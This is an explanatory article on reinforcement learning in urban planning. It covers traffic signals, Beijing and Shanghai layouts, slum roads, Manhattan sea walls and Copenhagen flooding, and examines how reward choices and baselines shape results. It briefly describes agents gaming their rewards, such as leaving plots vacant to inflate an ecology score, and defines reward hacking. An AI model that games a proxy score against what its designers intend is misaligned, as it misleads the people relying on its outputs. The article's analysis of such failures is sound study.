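# Reinforcement learning in urban planning and public policy: results, evaluation and failures

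## How a planning question becomes a learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a total score over time. Its best-known successes are in games such as backgammon and Go. Researchers have also used it to lay out neighbourhoods, decide when to raise flood defences, set tax rates and run traffic signals. Nearly all of this work happens inside a simulator, a computer model of a street, an economy or a population. A few public programmes have used related methods on real people to decide who gets a test at the border or a call from a health worker.

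The score in such work is a measure someone chose, and the city is usually simulated, so a high score is not automatically evidence that residents would be better off. How strong the evidence is depends on the details of each case, and describing those details requires some terms.

### Agents, states and rewards

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard textbook account. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. Training produces a learned policy, a computer function that gives the probability of each action in each state. This differs from a public policy, which is a government decision such as a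 tax schedule or a zoning plan.

This set-up is formally a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the reward for each move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. This requirement is hard to meet for a city. If the state lists the land use of every block but omits the leases, two blocks with the same land use look identical to the agent, even if their leases would make them respond quite differently to rezoning.

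The agent's objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Here π is the learned policy, R₁ is the reward after the first action, E is the average over all random outcomes, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, that is a little over eight minutes for a traffic signal that acts every five seconds and a century for a model with yearly steps.

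### One crossing, three steps

Suppose three cars are waiting on a main road and one on a side street that crosses it. These two queue lengths are the state. The action is which road gets the green light, and a green lets up to three cars through. The reward is minus the number of cars still waiting afterwards. Then three new cars arrive on the main road, none arrive on the side street, and the next step begins.

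| Step | Main road green every time | Reward | Side street first, then main road | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 main, 1 side left waiting | −1 | 3 main, 0 side left waiting | −3 |
| 2 | 0 main, 1 side left waiting | −1 | 3 main, 0 side left waiting | −3 |
| 3 | 0 main, 1 side left waiting | −1 | 3 main, 0 side left waiting | −3 |

With γ = 0.9, the first plan earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and the second earns −8.13. After t steps, 3t + 1 cars have arrived and at most 3t have left, so at least one car is waiting whatever the signal does. Keeping the main road green holds the number waiting to one at every step, so it is the optimal policy for any horizon and any discount factor. Under this policy, the driver on the side street waits forever. The agent has made no error, since the total reward over all cars is as high as it can be.

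This result depends on the main road being at full capacity. If a green lets four cars through instead of three, serving the side street first gives rewards of −3, −2 and −1, after which nobody waits. Over three steps, the discounted total is still worse than that of leaving the side-street driver waiting (−5.61 against −2.71). Over an unlimited future, serving the side street is better, because its total stays at −5.61 while leaving the driver waiting totals −10. But if γ is lowered to 0.5, leaving the driver waiting is again better, at −2 against −4.25. The choice of γ, a technical setting few residents are likely to have heard of, can therefore determine whether the driver ever gets a green light.

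Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* that queue lengths summed over time equal the total waiting time of all vehicles, so an agent rewarded with minus the queue length is minimising total waiting. They also warn that such rewards can give some vehicles "intolerable long waiting times". The state, like the reward, does not show how long each driver has waited, so a queue of one looks the same whether its driver arrived ten seconds or ten minutes ago.

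To remedy this, Raeis and Leon-Garcia add accumulated waiting times to the state and set the reward so that a driver who waits w steps incurs a total penalty of w + αw², where α sets the weight on long waits. In the first version of the crossing, with α = 2 and room for three cars per green, the side-street driver now adds a penalty of 3 in the first step, 7 in the second and 11 in the third. Letting that driver go makes three main-road cars wait one step each, which adds a penalty of 9 per step. By the third step, the agent therefore does better to give the side street its green. Raeis and Leon-Garcia trained agents on a simulated four-way junction and found that α = 2 reduced both the longest wait and the 95th-percentile wait compared with α = 0.

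Squaring the wait is only one way to define fairness. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) calls fairness "largely-overlooked" in signal control and lists earlier RL work that used the longest delay of any vehicle or the variation in waiting times. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) measures "maximum starvation", the longest unbroken period in which the average wait on any one approach stays above 60 seconds. Each of these measures could produce a different signal plan if used as a reward, so choosing among them is a public-policy decision, even when an engineer makes it in code.

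### How the agent improves

The best plan for the toy crossing can be worked out by hand. In larger problems the learned policy is usually a neural network, which a policy-gradient method adjusts. The agent acts many times in the simulator, and the method estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the result was than the agent's usual result from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Too large a step can ruin the learned policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), limits the step by clipping the score that the updates try to increase. At the usual setting, the score stops rising once a good action's probability passes 1.2 times its old value or a bad action's falls below 0.8 times. If the signal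 gave the side street a green with probability 0.10 and this turned out well, pushing the probability past 0.12 in the current round of updates would not raise the score further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

The "usual result" in that comparison comes from a second network, the value network, which estimates the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state onwards. At the crossing with room for three cars and γ = 0.9, the starting state has a value of −10 if the main road stays green. Serving the side street once brings a reward of −3 and leads to a state with a value of −30, so the advantage of that action is −3 + 0.9 × (−30) − (−10) = −20. Training moves the network's estimates towards the returns the agent obtains. These estimates matter most when the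 reward comes late, as when a program fills a whole district parcel by parcel and receives its score at the end, because they provide a baseline for judging the early choices. The value is only a prediction of reward, so it leaves out the driver's patience if the reward does.

A bandit is a simpler form of RL, named after the slot machine. It repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the result of each choice, but its choice affects only the immediate reward, not the next situation. A contextual bandit also sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's characteristics before a choice of treatment. A bandit would be unsuited to the crossing, because each green light affects the next queue. Bandits still have to explore, which means trying options that look inferior in case they are not. Sutton and Barto ran 2,000 artificial problems with ten options each, and a program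 that always took the option with the best record found the best one in only about a third of them. In a public service, exploration means that some people receive an option that current estimates rank lower, so that the programme can learn.

### When planners might want it

One attraction of reinforcement learning is that it can account for how each decision affects later ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the ride-hailing company DiDi, where sending a driver to the nearest passenger now can leave a district short of cars a few minutes later. DiDi's system learns how valuable it is to have a driver in each place, and an ordinary matching algorithm then uses those values to pair drivers with passengers. The learned part is small, and it accounts for the later effects that a one-off match leaves out.

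RL is also attractive because planning problems have so many possible combinations. Fifty parcels with five possible land uses each allow about 10³⁵ plans, and the parcels interact, since a school changes which uses suit the plot next door. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods which score only complete plans find it increasingly hard to search so many possibilities. An RL agent can instead base each choice on the neighbourhood as planned so far. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on applications of reinforcement learning in spatial resource allocation*, cite the demand for real-time answers as another reason to use RL, but they also note that it can fail to produce feasible plans when constraints are strict and numerous, as they are in planning law.

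Methods simpler than RL are often enough. If the transition probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming can compute the best policy by working backward from the value of later states. In Rawat's simulations, it generally matches or beats RL wherever it can run. For a single decision about where to put facilities, a commercial solver such as Gurobi can find the provably best answer to the basic problem. *Large-scale Urban Facility Location Selection with Knowledge-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a speed-up of more than 876 times for its RL method on a synthetic city with 3,000 regions and 300 facilities. That speed-up is useful when the problem must be solved every hour, but a city that sites its clinics once a decade can leave the solver running overnight.

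Genetic algorithms are another alternative. They keep a population of candidate plans, discard the weak ones and vary the strong ones. In the introduction to their textbook, Sutton and Barto acknowledge that such methods can work well when the space of policies is small, when good policies are common in it, or when there is plenty of time to search, as there often is in planning.

The most direct comparison of RL with plain search, and the least favourable to RL, is *CityPlanner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team built 5,670 planning problems from map data on Chinese cities, covering land allocation, new roads and charging stations, each at three sizes. They ran three search heuristics and three PPO planners on these problems. The best heuristic beat the best PPO planner in all nine settings, usually by a wide margin. On small road problems, for instance, it scored 0.717 against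 0.269. These results call for some caution, because the PPO planners were rivals to the team's own system and the team itself blames limited training data. That system, a language model also trained with RL, came first in eight of the nine settings, but on land allocation it led the best heuristic by less than 0.01. By contrast, Yang and colleagues report that RL beat genetic algorithms in planning around two Shanghai metro stations. The evidence does not support a general ranking, and a planner with a new problem would be wise to try the simpler search heuristics first.

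### Four questions for every case

The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", which is easier to achieve in chess than in housing. In the crossing example, the proxy leaves something out. A worse possibility is reward hacking, in which the agent raises the proxy in a way that lowers the outcome it stands for.

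How good a planner looks depends on the baseline, which is the method or existing practice it is compared with. On the large charging-station problems in *CityPlanner*, the best PPO planner scored 0.194, while one heuristic scored 0.020 and another 0.392. The same PPO result would therefore look like a nearly tenfold improvement if the first heuristic were the only baseline, or a failure if the second were.

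A learned policy can be tested in a simulator, by human judgement, or in the world. A simulator allows millions of trials at no risk, but performance may drop when the policy is used on real streets, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Planners can rate a proposed layout, but their ratings show what experts think of a drawing, not how people will live in the district. Field tests are rarer, and their gains tend to look modest. In a two-week trial across five cities, DiDi's system raised drivers' income by 1.342 per cent over a matching system that was already good.

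An agent's errors can harm some people more than others, and those people may have no power to stop it. In the same DiDi trial, drivers' income rose by nearly 2 per cent in one city and fell by 0.7 per cent in another, a difference hidden by the average. Rawat also reports that Meta's advertising business keeps half-trained bidding agents out of live auctions, because slightly poor bids could lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta can hold back an agent that would harm it, but the driver on the side street can't, because somebody else controls the signal.

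## Neighbourhood layouts in Beijing and Shanghai

The people who live in a planned neighbourhood don't choose the score used to design it, though that score affects how far they walk to a clinic. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained an agent that lays out schools, clinics, parks and other land uses over a few square kilometres and can then add roads. They based its score on the 15-minute city, the idea that residents should be able to reach everyday services within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. The agent matched or beat eight professional planners on that score, and later systems have used much of its design.

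### From map to graph

City blocks vary in shape and don't form a fixed grid like a Go board, so Zheng and colleagues represent a neighbourhood as a graph, which is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. The nodes are the plots of land, the road segments, the boundaries between plots, and the junctions where roads or boundaries meet. An edge joins two nodes that touch on the map. Each node is stored with its type, position, area and dimensions.

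The agent first places land uses one at a time, in an order the team fixed in advance: hospitals, schools, clinics, recreation, housing, parks, offices and then businesses. It decides only where each one goes. To place a school, it picks a graph edge between a vacant plot and a junction, such as the corner of an empty block, and hand-written rules cut a suitably sized plot from that corner. The cut creates new plots, boundaries and junctions, so the graph grows with each placement. Once the plan meets every requirement, any leftover land becomes open space. The agent then builds roads by turning one plot boundary into a road segment at each step.

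Each of the two stages can take about 100 steps, and the graph can contain 4,000 edges. To compare so many options, the agent uses a graph neural network, which gives each node a short list of numbers and updates them in rounds. In each round, the network computes a message for every edge from the numbers at its two ends, then adds the average of the messages on each node's edges to that node's numbers. After two rounds, the numbers for an empty plot reflect its neighbours and its neighbours' neighbours. The reward was 3.57 with two rounds, 3.14 with none and 3.50 with three, according to the supplement to *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*.

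Three more networks use these numbers. The land-use policy network scores every edge where the next facility could go and converts the scores into probabilities. The road policy network does the same for plot boundaries. In both networks, a filter called an action mask sets the probability of impossible choices to zero. The value network averages the numbers over the whole graph and predicts the final reward, since the agent receives no reward until a stage is complete.

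PPO, the method from the crossing example, adjusts all these networks over more than a million practice plans. In its first plans the agent put facilities of the same kind side by side, but after about 500 rounds of training it had learned to spread them out.

### What the scores measure

At the end of the land-use stage, the reward is α × Service + Ecology, where α sets the weight on services. At the end of the road stage, the reward is Traffic. The three scores are:

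Service = average over all residential blocks of (services within 500 m ÷ 5)

Ecology = residential area within 300 m of a park or open space ÷ total residential area

Traffic = (density + connectivity + spacing) ÷ 3

The five services are education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment. A block with a school, a clinic and shops within 500 m, but no offices or entertainment, scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. In the Traffic score, density is the length of road per unit of land. Connectivity is 1 ÷ (number of separate pieces of network) + 1 ÷ (1 + number of dead ends). Spacing has the same form and decreases with each road segment longer than 600 m or shorter than 100 m.

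These formulas are quick to compute, which is essential when an agent draws a million plans, but they simplify a lot. They measure distance in straight lines, so a clinic across a railway counts as near even if the closest bridge is a kilometre away. They count one school as serving every block within 500 m, however many children live there. They also count leftover land towards Ecology, with the same 300 m reach as a park, even if nothing is planted on it. When the team lowered α, the agent learned to leave plots vacant in different parts of the neighbourhood, because they would become open space at the end and raise the score.

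The weights also affect the kind of neighbourhood the agent plans. Zheng and colleagues requested one plan favouring services, with α = 2 and more facilities, and another favouring greenery, with α = 0.5 and more parks. The service plan scored 0.71 on Service and 0.60 on Ecology, while the green plan scored 0.43 and 0.89. The agent can produce either plan, but its output doesn't show a council which one residents would prefer.

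### Rival programs and eight planners

The team tested the agent on an artificial grid and on two Beijing communities, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, each about four square kilometres. In the Beijing communities, they kept the roads, the housing and a few other sites, and treated the rest of the land as vacant. The agent therefore planned roads only on the artificial grid.

The team compared the agent with other methods, including a rule that clusters facilities in the centre, a rule that spreads them apart and a genetic algorithm. They ran each method five times and applied a one-sided t test, which checks only for differences in the agent's favour. In Huilongguan, the agent averaged 0.71 on Service and 0.73 on Ecology, against 0.57 and 0.63 for the genetic algorithm. The gap was wider in Dahongmen, where the agent averaged 0.75 and 0.90, against 0.43 and 0.59. The Dahongmen results were statistically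 significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but the Huilongguan results were significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

Zheng and colleagues summarise the gains as "over 48.6%", which matches the average margin over the genetic algorithm across all seven comparisons. The genetic algorithm was a weak baseline because it only tuned the weights of a simple linear formula for rating sites, rather than searching among layouts. The average margin over the next-best method, another RL agent without the graph network, was about 22 per cent. This is good evidence that the graph network helps, but it doesn't show whether a heuristic that repeatedly improves a whole plan, like those that outperformed the PPO planners in *CityPlanner*, would have done as well.

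The team compared the agent with eight human planners, who had 3 to 13 years of experience and worked at University College London and at Chinese planning institutes and universities. They started from the same maps and requirements as the agent. In Huilongguan, the best planner on Service tied with the agent at 0.71 but scored only 0.40 on Ecology. In Dahongmen, the agent beat all eight planners on both scores. It scored 0.75 on Service and 0.90 on Ecology, while the highest planner scores were 0.66 and 0.78.

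Zheng and colleagues scored the planners' layouts with the same formulas they used to train the agent. The agent had practised on these formulas more than a million times, but the team does not mention showing them to the planners. Planners got no credit for grouping shops into a high street or keeping a school away from a busy road. The team attributes the planners' clusters to traditional habits of centralised planning. That may be right, but clusters are also useful to people who want to visit several shops in one trip, and the Service score does not measure that benefit. The comparison shows that the agent is better at maximising these two scores, which is expected because it was trained only to do that.

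### A vote among designers

A separate experiment came closer to an independent judgement. Five designers and the agent drew plans for both communities from the same sketched concepts, such as a recreation centre in one place and a strip of offices in another. The agent received an extra reward for following the concept. The team then showed 100 postgraduate-level designers ten pairs of plans, each with one by a designer and one by the agent, and asked which they preferred. The judges did not know who had drawn which plan.

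In the five Huilongguan pairs, the agent's plans won 63, 76, 85, 59 and 57 of the 100 votes. In Dahongmen they won 53, 47, 43, 57 and 51, if the chart lists the two sides in the same order for both communities. The reverse order would change the Dahongmen total by only two votes out of 500. Chance alone can easily split 100 votes 57 to 43, so only the three largest wins, all in Huilongguan, show a clear preference.

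The supplement lists the scores of all 20 plans, which makes it possible to set the votes beside the metrics.

| | Huilongguan: designers | Huilongguan: agent | Dahongmen: designers | Dahongmen: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Service | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average Ecology | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Votes (of 500) | 160 | 340 | 249 | 251 |

The judges' votes did not follow the Service scores. In Dahongmen, the agent's plans scored higher on Service in every pair, by about 12 per cent on average, but the judges were evenly split. In Huilongguan, the agent's plans scored lower on Service in four of the five pairs, but the judges preferred them by two to one. In the pair that the agent won by 85 votes to 15, its plan scored 0.08 lower on Service and 0.33 higher on Ecology. Perhaps the judges preferred greener plans, although the agent's 20 per cent lead on Ecology in Dahongmen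 did not visibly affect the vote.

Ten pairs are too few to determine what the judges were responding to, and nobody asked the residents of Huilongguan for their opinion. But trained designers looking at unlabelled drawings did find the agent's plans at least as good as their colleagues' work. This is a respectable result for a program that has no information about how a plan looks, and it is better evidence than the contest with the eight planners.

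### How much time the agent saves

Zheng and colleagues also report that the agent works 3,000 times faster than a designer. They compare the time a trained agent needs to produce a plan, less than a second, with the 50 to 100 minutes (3,000 to 6,000 seconds) that the designers took.

This leaves out the agent's training, which took about two days on one graphics processor. That is more than thirty times the designers' average of 84 minutes, so the designers were much faster for a single plan. The agent can make up the time when it reuses its training. In one test it produced new plans for the same community, with different numbers of schools and offices, without retraining. A new sketched concept takes more time, because the team trains the agent on each concept. Zheng and colleagues reply that a designer needs about ten years of training, which is a fair point, but a city can hire one who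 is already trained.

More importantly, drawing takes up only a small part of a planner's time. The team says a planning task takes several weeks of analysis, discussion and revision. If drawing took an hour and a half of that time, making it instantaneous would barely change when the plan was ready. Faster drawing is more likely to help by letting planners try many variants during a discussion, for example to see how walking distances would change if the council paid for two more clinics.

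### When the better score is the worse plan

Suppose a city can build a clinic on one of two sites in an area with four residential blocks: three small ones with 100 residents each and a tower with 700. The western site is within 500 m of the three small blocks, and the eastern site only of the tower. Service counts blocks, so for medical care the western site scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and serves 300 people, while the eastern site scores 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 and serves 700. An agent that maximises Service will choose the western site and leave 700 of the 1,000 residents without a clinic within 500 m.

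Weighting each block by its number of residents reverses the choice, because the western site then scores 0.30 and the eastern site 0.70. The ecology score is less affected because it counts residential area instead of blocks, but a tower still houses far more people per square metre of ground than a row of cottages. Zheng and colleagues do not report population-weighted scores, so it is hard to know how much the block count distorted the Beijing plans. Weighting by population is not obviously fair either, since a city that always builds where it reaches the most people may never serve blocks with few residents.

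Some decisions outside the agent's control, such as the number of facilities, matter more than the layout. Raising the number of facilities of each kind in Huilongguan from two to four increased the share of residential blocks with a given service within reach from about 30 per cent to about 55 per cent. That gain of 25 percentage points is more than three times the agent's 7-point lead over the average planner on Service. A council that wants better access might do more by paying for extra clinics than by finding better sites for the ones it has.

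Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out "hundreds of rules" in most of their experiments, such as making school plots wide enough for a playground and putting businesses near subway stations, where they do better. They also list land ownership, public rights of way, segregation and gentrification as things a real plan must consider. Treating everything except the housing as vacant land avoids most of these issues. In a real neighbourhood, an owner may refuse to sell, or a new park may raise nearby rents until the people it was meant for have to leave.

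Their main reply is that planners can add rules through the action mask, which already stops the agent from making impossible choices. They tried this with a rule against putting schools next to hospitals or clinics. An agent trained without the rule broke it. After further training with the rule in the mask, the agent kept schools and hospitals apart, while Service stayed at 0.64 and Ecology rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The team expects the approach to work with hundreds of rules.

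The reply works for rules that forbid a particular use in a particular place, and a mask could also exclude plots whose owners will not sell. But one rule is an easy test, because each further rule removes options, and a plan that satisfies a hundred may be hard to find or may not exist. Gentrification is a different kind of problem because no single placement causes it. It depends on who can afford to stay after the whole plan is in place, and the graph contains neither rents nor residents.

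Zheng and colleagues also stress that the agent is meant to assist planners. In their proposed workflow, planners sketch the concept, the agent fills in the layout and planners adjust the result. For qualities that are hard to put into a formula, the team suggests learning the reward from human preferences or testing plans in a simulated city. Dividing the work between planners and the agent in this way is sensible, as long as planners have the time and authority to reject a plan with a high score.

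### Roads between the houses

The same group has also worked on informal settlements, where many homes touch no road, so ambulances and water pipes cannot reach them. *Road Planning for Slums via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that turns gaps between houses into roads, one segment at a time, and earns a reward after each. The reward counts newly connected homes until every home has a road, then measures the reduction in travel distance between homes. Both stages also include construction cost, which the team equates with road length. Each place on the map is usually one house, so this reward largely avoids the problem of the tower block. The cost term is cruder because it leaves out any walls that would have to be moved to let a vehicle through.

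The team tested the agent on maps of four settlements in Harare, Cape Town and Mumbai. The main baseline was a heuristic search that Brelsford and colleagues published in 2018. In the Mumbai settlement, the agent connected every home with 29 road segments instead of 43, and trips on its finished network were 6 per cent shorter at almost the same cost.

Zheng, Su and colleagues conclude that their agent connects all homes fastest, but they exclude some simple methods from that ranking. One is a greedy rule that chooses each road segment for the access it adds. It needed 8, 13, 28 and 29 segments in the four settlements, while the agent needed 9, 13, 31 and 29. The greedy rule therefore did just as well at the most urgent aim, getting a road to every home. Its finished networks had longer trips and cost more, so the agent struck a better overall balance.

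### Simulated residents and a weighted score

In January 2026, Yong, Sun and colleagues tried to include residents' views in the reward in *Intelli-Planner*. Their agent chooses a land use for each plot without changing the plots' shapes. It maximises the sum of five scores, for service, ecology, economy, equity and satisfaction. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sets targets for each land use from data on the area and its population. The same model then rates the plan in the roles of residents, developers and the government, and these ratings make up the satisfaction score.

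The equity score shows how hard it is to turn a value into a formula. For schools and hospitals, it equals e^(−gap/800), where the gap is the difference in metres between the shortest and longest distances from a residential area to its nearest facility of that type. If these distances are 200 m and 1,000 m for schools, the score is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If every area is 2 km from a school, the gap is zero and the score is 1, the maximum. The equity score alone would therefore reward such a plan, although the service score counts against it.

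Yong and colleagues tested the system on neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, where its layouts had total scores 45, 32 and 27 per cent higher than the existing ones. Assigning land uses at random also beat the existing layout in all three cities. The team's explanation is that experts drew up the existing plans decades ago, and these may not suit current goals. Alternatively, the score may leave out much of what makes a neighbourhood work, since randomly reassigning land uses in central Madrid seems unlikely to improve it. The simulated stakeholders preferred the existing layout to the random one in every city. The team checked how much these simulated ratings varied and found that a four-step scale from "poor" to "excellent" gave more consistent results than a continuous one, although consistent ratings can still be wrong about what actual residents want.

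*CityPlanner*, which Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026, partly fixes the problem with counting blocks. Its land-allocation score weights meeting the required mix of land uses at 0.6 and the share of demand within reach at 0.3, then subtracts penalties for cost and broken rules. If demand is proportional to population, the clinic by the tower now scores higher than the one by the small blocks.

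The planner is a language model that reads the map files, writes and runs its own programs, and submits a plan to a scoring program. It then revises the plan, keeping a revision only if the score improves. Before training, the model produced a valid plan for fewer than a quarter of the problems, but after training all its plans were valid.

The test is also harder than the one in Beijing, because the team scored the planners on 378 areas held back from training. On the large land-allocation problems, a PPO planner with a graph network, the planner most similar to the Tsinghua agent, scored 0.28, while the best search heuristic scored 0.45. The Tsinghua agent trained for two days on the same community it was planning, so these scores do not refute the Beijing results, but they suggest that such an agent may need that much training in each new place.

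### Towers around a Shanghai metro station

The Beijing agent does not account for building height or the cost of demolition. Yang and colleagues added both in a November 2026 study of the areas around two Shanghai metro stations, Xintiandi in the centre and Jinjing Road further out. Their agent chooses a place for each land use and a floor area ratio, which is a building's total floor space divided by the area of its plot. The limit is 4 for office blocks and 2.5 for housing.

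The reward has four parts. Density, with a weight of 0.5, measures floor space near the station, counting offices more than shops and shops more than homes. Predicted metro use has a weight of 0.25, the mix of land uses 0.05, and feasibility 0.2. Feasibility falls as the plan demolishes or builds more floor space. This is better than treating land as vacant, but the demolition measure counts only volume, so clearing a block of flats lowers feasibility by the same amount as clearing an empty warehouse of equal size.

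At Xintiandi, the agent scored 1.04 and the best genetic algorithm 0.58, a lead of 78 per cent. Nearly all of that lead comes from office density, which has a weight of 0.25 and reached a value of 3.34. It therefore contributed 0.83 points, about four-fifths of the agent's total, while residential density contributed 0.001. The other components cannot rise nearly as far, so an agent can gain more by concentrating offices around the station than by improving any other component.

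Yang and colleagues then asked 19 people with backgrounds in transport and land-use planning, including students, researchers and practitioners, to set the weights. For Xintiandi, the panel cut the weight on density from 0.5 to 0.23 and raised the weight on the mix of uses from 0.05 to 0.27. When the team reran both methods with the panel's weights, the agent still outperformed the genetic algorithm, but its lead fell to 13 per cent at Xintiandi and from 59 to 24 per cent at Jinjing Road. The size of the agent's advantage therefore depends heavily on who chooses the weights.

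The panel also reviewed a plan for Xintiandi. Almost two-thirds named its density and its design as strengths. Some members objected that it ignored the area's history and could have been drawn for any station. Others worried that a cluster of tall offices would leave pedestrians hot and without enough shade. The reward has no term for any of these concerns. Yang and colleagues treat them as a reason to revise the weights or constraints and run the agent again, but that would help only if someone first found a way to measure local character or shade.

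None of the five project teams reports that anyone has built from its plans. But Zheng, Su and colleagues report that settlements in South Africa and India have adopted an older method, the heuristic search that their agent outscored.

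## When to raise a sea wall: flood defence under uncertain sea levels

A city can add to a sea wall decades after building it, once it has seen how far the sea has risen. This makes flood defence a sequence of decisions, unlike a neighbourhood plan that an agent draws once. In Manhattan, more than $50 billion of property stands on land with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. *A Flood Damage Allowance Framework for Coastal Protection With Deep Uncertainty* estimates that average flood losses there could grow from $0.1 billion a year to about $1.6 billion by 2070.

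In *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to decide every ten years how high Manhattan's sea wall should be. In simulation, its plans cost much less than a fixed wall. Much of that saving probably comes from revising the plan as the sea rises, which other methods can do too.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a city thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the sea will rise slowly and a 40 per cent chance that it will rise fast, and that it will learn which in 25 years. A high wall costs $100 million today and stops every flood. A low wall costs $40 million and is enough if the sea rises slowly. The city can raise it later for $70 million. If the sea rises fast and the wall stays low, floods cause $10 million of damage a year for the following 30 years. (All these numbers are invented.)

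| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if the sea rises fast | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall now | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Low wall, never raised | $40m | $340m | $160m |
| Low wall, raised at once if needed | $40m | $110m | $68m |
| Low wall, raised if needed over ten years | $40m | $210m | $108m |

Building the wall in two stages costs $110 million if the sea rises fast, more than building it high at the start. Waiting still saves $32 million on average, because in six cases out of ten the city never has to pay for the extra height.

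In the last row, raising the wall takes ten years. Floods cause $100 million of damage in the meantime, which makes the high wall cheaper than waiting. The two choices cost the same when the delay is eight years. Such long delays are realistic. *A yearly maximum sea level simulator and its applications*, a study of Stockholm, assumes that protection starts to work ten years after the sea reaches the level that triggers a decision. A city can allow for the delay by choosing a lower trigger, but then it acts on weaker evidence and will sometimes pay for height it doesn't need.

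### An agent for Manhattan

The Manhattan agent, described in Princeton Engineering's *AI technique boosts climate change defenses*, faces a longer version of this problem. Every ten years until 2100, it observes how far the sea has risen and decides how much to add to the existing wall. Each decision takes account of roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea-level rise and the responses to them.

The method minimises the sum of spending on defences and estimated flood damage. In Princeton Engineering's illustration, a $30 million wall that allows $15 million of damage is better than a $10 million wall that allows $50 million. An earlier version of the method, described in *Tuning deep flooding risk with adaptive strategy* (2019), combined projections of sea level and storm surge with data on individual buildings and estimated construction costs.

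One baseline is a wall built for the historic 100-year flood plus a projected rise in sea level, the approach that New York and other coastal cities currently use. Another is a wall raised on a schedule based on climate projections. PreventionWeb's summary of the study also lists Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives, and dynamic programming.

The agent's expected cost was 6 to 36 per cent lower than that of the conventional methods under moderate emissions (the standard scenario SSP2-4.5) and 9 to 77 per cent lower under high emissions (SSP5-8.5). The team then let the agent combine walls with flood-proofing buildings and moving people off low-lying land, which cut costs by a further 5 per cent under moderate emissions and 15 per cent under high.

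The ranges are wide, presumably because the methods compared with RL differ so much in quality. If the two ends of each range correspond to the best and worst of these methods, then under moderate emissions a plan that costs $100 with the worst method costs about $68 with the best conventional method and $64 with RL. A city that now builds fixed walls would get most of the benefit by switching to any good adaptive method, and RL would add a little more.

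### When the projections are wrong

A city that can revise its plan also has less to lose from a bad forecast. Suppose the city in the example wrongly puts the chance of a fast rise at 10 per cent instead of 40. If it must choose a wall permanently, it will build the low one, expecting it to cost $70 million on average. The true average is $160 million, $60 million more than for the high wall. If the city can raise the wall quickly, the wrong forecast costs it nothing, because building low and waiting is the best plan under either probability. If construction takes ten years, the same mistake costs $8 million.

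Feng and colleagues found a similar advantage in their simulations, where the RL strategy lost less than conventional methods when the climate differed from what planners had assumed. In their 2024 preprint, they add that "preparing for the worst" makes more economic sense when plans can adapt. Robert Kopp, one of the team, explains in MacPherson's *The most cost-effective approaches to protect against rising seas are flexible, adaptable* that a city acting only once will suffer large damage if it gives too little weight to the possibility of a very high sea, and will overspend if it gives too much.

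This protection against bad forecasts works only if the warning comes early enough. If ice sheets broke up quickly after decades of slow change, the faster rise might appear in tide-gauge records too late for a city that needs ten years to build. Tests with wrong projections cover only the errors that researchers thought to simulate, so they leave part of the sim-to-real gap unmeasured.

### Cloudbursts in Copenhagen

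In 2011 a sudden downpour flooded Copenhagen and caused about 6 billion kroner (€805 million) of damage. In *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation* (March 2026), Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues use RL to plan how transport in the inner city could keep running in such storms. The paper is the latest in a series that began with a 2024 workshop paper.

The team divides the inner city into 29 zones. Each year from 2024 to 2100, the agent can leave each zone unchanged or add one of seven measures, such as a storage tank or porous asphalt. This allows about 4 × 10²⁰¹⁶ plans. The simulator draws one day of rain per year from official Danish projections, and a flood model calculates where the water collects. A transport model then estimates how the water would slow, divert or stop 84,000 trips, 78 per cent of them on foot. The reward is minus the total cost in kroner of road damage, delays,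 cancelled trips, construction and maintenance. As in the Beijing project, PPO trains a graph network, which here passes information between neighbouring zones.

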